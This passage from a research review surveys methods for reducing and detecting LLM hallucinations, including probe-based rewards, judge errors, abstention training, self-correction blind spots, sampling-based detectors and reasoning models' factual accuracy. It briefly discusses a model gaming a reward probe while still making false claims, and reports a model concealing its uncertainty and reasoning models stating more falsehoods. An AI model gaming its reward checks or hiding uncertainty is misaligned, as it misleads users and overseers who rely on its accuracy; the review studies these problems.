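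Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY cut hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and reduced recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall here is the share of questions the trained model still answers, out of those the original model could answer correctly. Both effects were larger for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

### Using activations as the reward

Searching the web for every claim is expensive, and Obeso and colleagues had shown that probes can detect many false details from a model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used such probes to train a model to correct itself. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and tested the method on Gemma 3 12B:

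1. **Find.** One probe marks the claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. **Respond.** When the second probe gives a high score, the system asks the model, in a separate prompt, whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. **Score.** A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance.
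4. **Train.** Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes. The probes then provided the factual part of the reward. This cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

The full system, which chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Better first answers accounted for 10 of those percentage points, and correcting or retracting false claims accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting each correction into the answer before the model continued, which reduced errors in the text that followed. Supporters of generation-time correction hope for this effect, and it does not depend entirely on the new training. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced the untrained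 model's hallucinations by about 31%.

The system still left most of the false claims uncorrected. The probes detected 56% of them, and of those the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The system therefore fixed about 12 of every 100 false claims and retracted about 20.

The trained model did not learn to make fewer claims. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training. With inserted corrections, the average fell to 59.1.

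The probes were also better than the model's written judgements at picking good responses. When each method chose among 256 responses from the untrained model, the probes' success rate was nearly 15 points higher. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between what a model's scores indicated about flaws and what it wrote in its critiques.

A model rewarded by a probe might learn to produce activations that score well on the probe while still making false claims. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. They found no sign of evasion but accept that longer training might produce it.

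Other researchers are extending the idea. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses internal signals as a reward for systems that retrieve documents. *PAIR* (2026) reports that simple probes fail when earlier turns of a conversation contain errors, and adds information from the model's attention to make the reward more reliable. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proposes a probe that predicts whether a revision will correct an answer or introduce an error. Training could then reward corrections and penalise new errors, though the proposal still calls for independent checks of the results and tests for reward hacking.

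### When the judge is wrong

All these methods pass the scorer's errors on to the model. For example, a model trained on VeriScore's "unsupported" label may learn to avoid true claims that a search cannot confirm, because they lower its reward just as false claims do.

Using the same kind of scorer for training and testing can hide such problems. Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both. Chen and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original. The two versions use different language models but follow the same procedure. They did not use human checkers because of the cost, which Min and colleagues had estimated at $4 per answer. Goodfire's tests relied on the same Gemini procedure that labelled the probes' training examples, although the team also audited some labels by hand.

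The choice of judge can change what the model learns. Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained with Gemini Flash as the judge than with the stricter GPT-OSS-120B. The problem is smaller for short questions with known answers. The TruthRL model's rate of wrong answers on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judges.

Judging is also easier when the model's answer should come from a supplied text, because the judge can check the answer against the full source, which is not available for a biography. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long records of user behaviour and then answers questions about them. During training, a judge compared each answer with the original record, and the fabrication rate fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed close to 91.5%. Human ratings showed the same trend.

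### New subjects and missing facts

The habit of abstaining seems to carry over better to new questions than to new models or prompts. After Gemma-2-9B was trained on TriviaQA, the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 44.2% to 56.0% on HotpotQA and from 50.0% to 58.2% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. More than two-fifths of its attempted answers were still wrong on both. Training on factual questions with TruthRL also reduced wrong answers to school arithmetic from 16.3% to 12.7%, so the method can affect reasoning errors too.

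A model trained on another model's examples may not learn when to abstain. Gemma-2-9B declined to answer about 16% of TriviaQA questions after training on its own examples, but only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since Qwen's examples show which questions Qwen gets wrong, and Gemma may know the answers to many of them.

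Wang and colleagues found that abstention can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer refused any unanswerable questions. They advise developers to include the instruction in a deployed model's standing instructions.

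None of these training methods is a good way to teach a model facts it lacks. FLAME's experiments suggest that training a model to state facts it does not know can increase hallucination, and KLCF by design rewards only what the original model can already express. If none of the eight sampled answers names Dulce Berenguer as Afonso II's mother, her name will not appear on the checklist. The truth score may teach the model to stop naming Urraca, but the model will then have to omit the mother's name.

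Giving a model the relevant facts when it answers a question avoids this limit. In TruthRL, the model gave more correct answers after training only when it also had retrieved documents. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their reward with a search engine, so that a model could learn to notice a doubtful detail and look it up before including it in a long answer.

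## Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

A model cannot look up a doubtful detail, or correct it from memory, unless something marks it as doubtful. Supporters of self-review think a model can often spot such details itself, because it has information it did not use in its answer. Sceptics such as Huang and colleagues think revision fails mainly because models judge their own answers badly.

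Correction involves three separate skills. Detection is recognising that an answer is wrong, location is finding the error, and repair is replacing it with something right. Kumar and colleagues' model divided 192 by 7 and gave a remainder of 1. To correct this, it would have had to reject the answer (detection), identify the last step as the error (location), and work out the right remainder, 3 (repair). When the answer is a single fact, such as the name of Afonso II's mother, there is nothing to locate, and repair requires knowledge that the model may lack.

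### Repairing an error at a known location

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of reasoning problem, and recorded the location of the first mistake, if any, in each. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about the mistakes. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

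To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake when the true location was known, the team deleted the solution from the first wrong step onwards, had the model write a different step, and let it finish from there. As a control, the team repeated the procedure from a random step.

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
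|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Some right answers changed because a solution can reach the right answer despite a mistake along the way. Giving PaLM 2 the true location of the error raised the fix rate on every task, so finding the error was clearly one obstacle. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, though PaLM 2 had only one new attempt at each. The phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title therefore somewhat overstates the result.

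Models have since become much better at locating errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, averaged 84% across the five tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4 when it also had to judge each solution as a whole. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length averaged 65%, and the ordinary version averaged 47%.

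However, knowing where an error is does not always help a model much in correcting it. In a test reported in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its solution was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors within three attempts. When an automatic detector also marked the suspect words, the model corrected 19.9%. The marks were imperfect, but most of these errors seem to have been hard to repair as well as to find.

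### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured how well models detect and correct their own mistakes in school arithmetic. Three models each solved 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K. For every wrong solution, Li asked the model whether the solution was correct and, in a separate test, asked it to check the solution and fix any errors. A further test added the model's own guess about which step was wrong.

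| Model | Right at first | Errors | Detected | Fixed | Fixed with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude fixed nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it must often have solved the problem from scratch without first recognising a mistake. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

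Guesses at the error's location lowered the fix rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because many were wrong. DeepSeek's fix rate rose, although the paper's abstract says the guesses hurt all three models.

Li calls it a paradox that the two weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors than the strongest one. He argues that a strong model's few remaining errors are harder to fix because they tend to come from misreading the problem or faulty reasoning, whereas a weaker model's are often just miscalculations. By his count, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

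The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and fixing three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The evidence about depth is even weaker, because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% are not possible with 30 errors but would fit nine, so the classification may cover only a few of its errors.

Another, simpler possibility is that a model with 94% accuracy fails mostly on the hardest problems, which would be hard to correct whatever kind of error it made.

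*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by giving every model the same errors to correct. On one set of arithmetic solutions with errors added, Qwen2.5-72B recovered in 58.0% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter version in 19.0%. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 27.5% and Llama 3.1 8B in 1.9%. The Qwen3 models showed no such trend with size, but none of these results suggests that stronger models are generally worse at correcting errors. If Li's gap is real, it probably comes from differences in the errors each model still makes. That supports half of his explanation, but it does not show that those errors are misreadings rather than slips on difficult problems.

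### The same error from the user and from the model

GPT-4 and o3 were looking for mistakes in PaLM 2's work, and a model may treat its own mistakes differently. Tsui's main experiment tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the first version, the user asks a question and also gives a wrong answer, such as "What is 1 + 1?" and "The answer is 3". In the second, the user asks only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

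Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally often whether the error is in its own answer or in the user's message, and 1 means it never recovers when the error is in its own answer. If the model never corrects the error in the user's message either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0, because there is no evidence that the model could have corrected it.

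All three tests covered reasoning or very simple knowledge. The easiest had questions like the one above. The second had solutions to school arithmetic problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and the third had solutions to harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model had made itself. The table gives average accuracy for 14 openly available models that had not been trained to reason at length.

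| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Model's answer followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot on the arithmetic averages is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. It averaged 64.5% across all the models and tests. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a user write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

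Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. In Tsui's terms, they failed to activate that ability.

Every answer in these tests was wrong, so they don't measure the break rate, and "Wait" might also lead a model to abandon right answers, as Huang and colleagues' prompt to "find problems" did. The two versions also differ in where the model begins. When the error is in a user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the error is in its own answer, it has already reached a natural place to stop. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose error it is.

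### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui blames the training examples. People who write example answers usually polish them, so the examples rarely show a mistake being corrected. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none of the words that often begin a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

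Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it seems to have learned a habit rather than new knowledge. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The model's activations also differ depending on whose message contains the error. When Tsui shifted the activations towards the pattern for a user's message, Llama's accuracy on arithmetic errors in its own answers rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it probably works another way.

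Von Recum and colleagues found a similar role for expressions of doubt. They took problems that nine reasoning models had solved, inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact into each model's working, and let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Rewording the model's earlier steps without changing their meaning removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell.

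### Errors the models had really made

Experiments with inserted errors show that a model can miss a mistake it is able to correct, but, as Tsui acknowledges, they don't measure how often this happens in normal use. A model that can add 1 and 1 almost never writes 3, so an experimenter has to insert that error. The errors a model makes by itself are mostly on questions beyond its knowledge or skill.

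Tsui therefore also collected three small models' own wrong answers and gave each one back, in a user's message, to the model that had produced it. The models now corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For factual errors, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130 and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76, or about 18 of 206 in total.

The model apparently could have corrected those 18 errors, since it gave the right answer when the error seemed to be someone else's. It may have been unable to correct the other 188, or a different prompt might have led it to correct some of them. Tsui treats the percentages as a minimum for what the models could have caught, although a few of the successes may have been lucky second attempts.

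For hallucination, these small figures matter more than the 64.5%, because they suggest that models of this size would leave most of their false statements uncorrected when reviewing them, even if they treated the statements as someone else's. Larger models may well catch more of their own errors, but Tsui did not run this test on them.

### Dividing the reasoning into steps

Two other attempts to improve detection change what the model sees when it checks its work. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, suspected that models locate errors badly because ordinary working is one continuous text with no clear divisions. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one step at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. It then repeats this cycle:

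1. **Verify.** The model, or an answer key in some experiments, judges whether the answer is right. If so, the cycle ends.
2. **Locate.** The model reads the numbered steps and names the first one that is wrong.
3. **Go back.** The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

The team tested eight models on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. To measure how well each model located errors, they compared the step it chose with the consensus of three Claude models. With numbered steps, 36% to 90% of a model's choices removed the first error, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% with continuous text. New attempts that started before the first error succeeded 2.7 times as often as those that started after it. When an answer key was used to identify wrong answers, the method corrected 34% more of them with numbered steps than with continuous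 text.

Without the answer key, detecting errors was again the weak point. Over all rounds, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but also 25.1% of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and changed 3.9% of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the method raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 73%.

With each round of checking, the models flagged a larger share of the wrong answers but became much worse at recognising right ones. Selection may explain part of this decline. An answer leaves the cycle as soon as the model accepts it, so later rounds contain mostly questions on which the model has already rejected an answer. Whatever the cause, the model may replace a right answer that stays in the cycle, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

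Samanta and colleagues also tried hiding the answer from the model while it responded to its checking questions, as Chain-of-Verification does. This raised the share of wrong answers flagged from 55% to 59% without causing more false alarms. When the model could also use its comments from the check in later steps, the method equalled or beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification for every model with at least 14 billion parameters.

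### Reviewing in a fresh session

A more drastic way to hide the earlier work is to start a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the finished text and a request to review it, but not the instructions or discussion that had produced it. If a model is less critical of its own words than of a user's, as Tsui found, a new conversation should make it a better reviewer.

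The test used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. These included factual errors, such as crediting a technical standard to the wrong company, as well as contradictions, omissions and bugs. Recall is the share of planted errors found, and precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
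|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single ordinary review was too small to rule out chance. The fresh review found 48% of the factual errors, while the single ordinary review found 50%.

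The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that the records for one of the three ordinary-review runs might not be genuine model output. Without that run, the advantage over an ordinary review was no longer statistically significant. Language may also have affected the results, because the fresh sessions reviewed Korean texts in English while the others used Korean. For someone who wants a second review anyway, a new session seems the better choice, but even the best method missed about 70% of the planted errors.

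### Disagreement between samples

Other detectors ask the model the original question several times and look for disagreement, instead of asking it to judge its answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reason that a model will repeat a fact it has learned well, while claims it makes up will vary from one attempt to the next.

In their method, the model writes its main answer and then 20 more at a higher temperature. For each sentence of the main answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else 0.5, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. A sentence with 15 "no" judgments and 5 "yes" judgments would score 0.75.

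They tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences. The method identified the false sentences considerably better than low token probabilities did, and it needs only the model's text output.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a related measure for single answers. The model answers a question ten times, and a second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is

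SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each group and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, *p* is just the group's share of the sampled answers. If all the answers agree, the entropy is 0, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

The team tested six open models on four sets of factual questions and one set of simple arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

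For biographies, the system splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then compares several new answers with the original claim. The system can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and gave a false alarm.

### A guessed birthday and a repeated misconception

DeepSeek-V3's three answers about Adam Kalai's birthday are a good case for these methods. Suppose a model is asked three times when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and always answers 4 July 1776. This is a common misconception, and the TruthfulQA test accepts 2 August. Suppose also that a model gives the correct date of birth for Fumio Kishida three times. For the SelfCheckGPT score, the first answer is the main one and the other two are the samples.

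| Question | Answers | Correct? | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai's birthday | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January | No | 1.10 | 1 |
| Signing of the Declaration | 4 July 1776, three times | No | 0 | 0 |
| Kishida's date of birth | 29 July 1957, three times | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The three birthdays form three groups, each with a one-third share, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. Both methods detect a guess, but neither supplies the right date.

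The misconception gets the same scores as the true date of birth. Drawing more samples would not help, because the model keeps giving the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them in training.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of about 0.91 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.44 to 0.52 for self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.50. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples, so this failure follows almost directly from the definition. But other kinds of detector, including probes, also did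 worse on these errors.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models get stronger, sampling may therefore be unable to detect a growing share of their factual errors. This result is better evidence than Li's that the errors left in stronger models are harder to catch, although it concerns facts rather than arithmetic.

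A second model can help detect errors, because two models often learn different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues passed Qwen's answers through the Llama model and trained a probe on both models' activations. On trivia, this raised the AUC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The second model provides external feedback, so this improvement does not show that Qwen can tell when it is wrong. The method may also fail on the most widespread misconceptions, which are likely to appear in both models' training data.

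## Whether longer reasoning reduces false statements

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, often questioning and revising steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), training teaches such models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Many people use these models every day, which tests self-correction on a far larger scale than any experiment with prompts. In 2025, several reasoning models made more false statements than ordinary models, though they should have made fewer if questioning and revising steps reduced hallucination.

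### How rewarding right answers produces doubt

Developers don't have to reward doubt directly to get this behaviour. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to one problem and a program checks each final answer. Each solution then gets an advantage,

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *R* is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Training makes the text of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

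Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem that ends with dividing 192 by 7. Six give the remainder as 1. The other two also give 1 at first, but then write "wait, 7 × 27 is 189" and change the answer to 3. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two right solutions an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones an advantage of −0.58. The reward depends only on the final answer, but "wait" and the check after it appear only in the solutions that training reinforces, so the model learns to write both more often.

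Reasoning models correct themselves within a single response, whereas SCoRe needs two separate attempts and a bonus for improvement. They do seem to have this habit, since Tsui found that they had little or none of the blind spot that the word "Wait" removed in ordinary models. But his tests covered arithmetic and very simple knowledge, where the model could work out or easily recall the right answer.

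### Why the habit need not help with facts

A model cannot calculate Adam Kalai's birthday from his name. If it gives eight wrong dates, all eight get the same reward, so it learns nothing from the question. If one date happens to be right, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, and training reinforces the lucky guess along with any invented recollection that came before it. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong date, so guessing can raise the reward but not lower it.

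*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) calls this loss of caution the "hallucination tax." Wei and colleagues saw it in their TruthRL experiments when they rewarded only correct answers, and avoided it by scoring wrong answers below abstentions.

Even when training includes factual questions, it can improve a model's mathematics much more than its factual accuracy. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.4 to 73.4. It improved only from 48.0 to 51.1 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination, and from 9.1 to 9.7 on HotpotQA, although the training data included 2,000 HotpotQA questions.

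### Reasoning and ordinary models on long answers

Chen and colleagues at Meta compared two well-known reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. They used the same six sets of requests for long factual answers as in their training experiments and again checked the claims with VeriScore. They also had GPT-4o choose between each reasoning model's answer and the ordinary model's.

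| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (ordinary) | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

The reasoning models' hallucination rates were 10 and 13 percentage points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts', and their precision was lower on all six sets. QwQ did give more true information. On LongFact, its supported claims rose from about 34 to 43 per answer, but its unsupported claims rose from roughly 12 to 33. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3.

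GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the reasoning models' answers when comparing how well the answers followed the request. A fuller or better organised answer can be preferred on that basis even if it contains more errors, so training a model on such preferences could make its answers more popular but less accurate.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code. Their own experiment supports this, because Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate when it was trained to reason with a reward for factual accuracy. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't have to increase hallucination. The experiment is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself caused the improvement, since factual training has also helped models that answer directly. In the first stage of training, when the model only imitated its own most accurate reasoned answers, precision rose by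 10.9 points but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, so some of that early gain probably came from saying less.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also links hallucination to how developers trained the models. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, reasoning models hallucinate more in certain settings, especially because of this training and because their uncertainty is a poor guide to whether they are right.

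### OpenAI's results from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's tests showed a similar problem in 2025. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, o1 had a hallucination rate of 44%, the newer o3 51% and o4-mini 79% (PC Gamer, *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*). TechSpot reports that o3 and o4-mini also hallucinated more than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

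All three models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before answering, so the difference between 44% and 79% must have some other cause. For o4-mini, a likely cause is its size, because a small model can store fewer facts. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of the GPT-5.6 family, larger models also tended to be more accurate.

The 2026 tests use ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counts how often a new model makes any error in its reply and how often it repeats the reported one. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors much less often. OpenAI (2026) reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with especially large improvements at very low reasoning settings.

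Astra's better results at low effort are hard to credit to longer reasoning. They suggest that much of its advantage comes from the model itself, which may know more or be better at judging what it knows. The smaller gap at high effort is weak evidence that reasoning helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an invented example, if Sol made errors in 50% of conversations at low effort and 30% at high effort, while Astra made errors in 20% and 15%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15 because Sol gained more from the extra reasoning. The gap could also shrink if more reasoning made Astra worse.

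The choice of conversations also favours newer models. Each one is in the test because an earlier model failed on it, so a new model could do better here without being more accurate in general. OpenAI separately simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the simulation, it concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5, which could reduce confident errors without improving recall. The simulation also seems to have predicted an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI discounts this increase because fabricated facts are very rare and the model that judges them is imprecise.

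OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* likewise advertises "a significant step up on factuality" over the previous Terra model. Comparing two generations at the same reasoning effort measures the new model's improvement, but measuring the effect of reasoning requires comparing low and high effort on the same model.

### Separating reasoning from search and abstention

HalluHard showed that search alone can greatly reduce a reasoning model's hallucination rate. A test that isolates the effect of longer reasoning would therefore use one model without search, vary only how long it reasons, and count abstentions separately from right and wrong answers.

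Prompting experiments come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they change whether the model reasons first without changing its weights. Their results are mixed. Telling a model to think step by step removed every error on Zhang and colleagues' senator questions and slightly raised accuracy on HotpotQA in Tie and colleagues' benchmark. But it lowered the precision of Llama 2 70B Chat's lists of politicians.

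The senator questions had only two possible answers, and the model could avoid a hasty "yes" by first recalling which senators it knew. Reasoning step by step also helps on HotpotQA, because each question combines several facts. But listing politicians requires recalling many separate facts, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to add a wrong name.

### When the working builds on a false premise

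Long reasoning can also build a convincing argument on one false fact. Suppose a model is asked for the maternal grandfather of Afonso II of Portugal and starts by naming Urraca of Castile as his mother. It then correctly identifies Urraca's father as Alfonso VIII of Castile and gives him as the answer. Afonso's mother was Dulce, so the right answer is her father, Ramon Berenguer IV of Barcelona. If the model checks only its last step, it will miss the error, because Alfonso was Urraca's father.

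Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how well reasoning models recover from a bad start, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They took a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They put this text at the beginning of the model's reasoning, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. For comparison, they did the same with the unaltered solution.

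| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after a wrong start | Tokens written after a correct start | Tokens written after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

The altered number greatly reduced accuracy, even though the word "Alternatively" prompted the model to try another approach. Qwen3-8B wrote only about 2% more after a wrong start, so the length of its reasoning was a poor sign of whether it had found the error.

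This test probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the altered text looked like a nearly finished solution and was mostly sound. On a separate benchmark that gave models a flawed first step for each problem, the performance of eight open reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%. Von Recum and colleagues also found that reasoning models usually recovered from a single wrong step or invented fact. Models can often correct an early error that stands out, but they are more likely to accept one that fits the surrounding text.

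Liao and colleagues found a way to handle bad starts that uses less computation than reasoning for longer. They generated 64 openings, scored them with a second model and continued only the most promising ones, which cut computation by up to 70% without lowering accuracy. The method suits mathematics, where a scorer can recognise a promising approach, but for the question about Afonso, the scorer would need information about who his mother was.

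Models sometimes reason from a false premise even though they can give the correct fact when asked for it separately. Hu and colleagues gave 2,500 problems to ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger Qwen model found the faulty step and classified it. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned that fact into a separate question and put it to the smaller model without the rest of the working. The smaller model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations.

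Similarly, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false supporting claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately. In both experiments, the surrounding text seems to have led the model to contradict something it could recall. But Hu and colleagues took their problems from a collection they also used for mathematical training, so many of the "facts" were probably mathematical. The share could be quite different for dates and names. They also examined only reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and relied on another model to find the errors.

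### Penalising unsupported steps

If training rewards only the final answer, a false step in a successful solution gets the same credit as the true ones. Hu and colleagues therefore adjust the credit for each step. The model compares the step with its other attempts at the same problem. Each attempt scores the step 1 if it supports it, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and attempts that reached the right answer get more weight.

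Suppose two attempts with correct answers contradict a step, and one with a wrong answer supports it. If correct attempts have a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0.5, the step scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. A step with an unusually low score gets less credit than the others if the solution succeeds, and more of the blame if it fails. Limiting this adjustment keeps training stable.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, this method raised the MATH-500 score from 73.4 with ordinary GRPO to 74.6, and the HaluEval score from 51.1 to 52.4. FSPO, an earlier method that rewards factual accuracy in each step, did better on HaluEval, at 54.3. The newer method's small gain on HaluEval is not surprising because, like SelfCheckGPT, it misses any falsehood that the model repeats every time.

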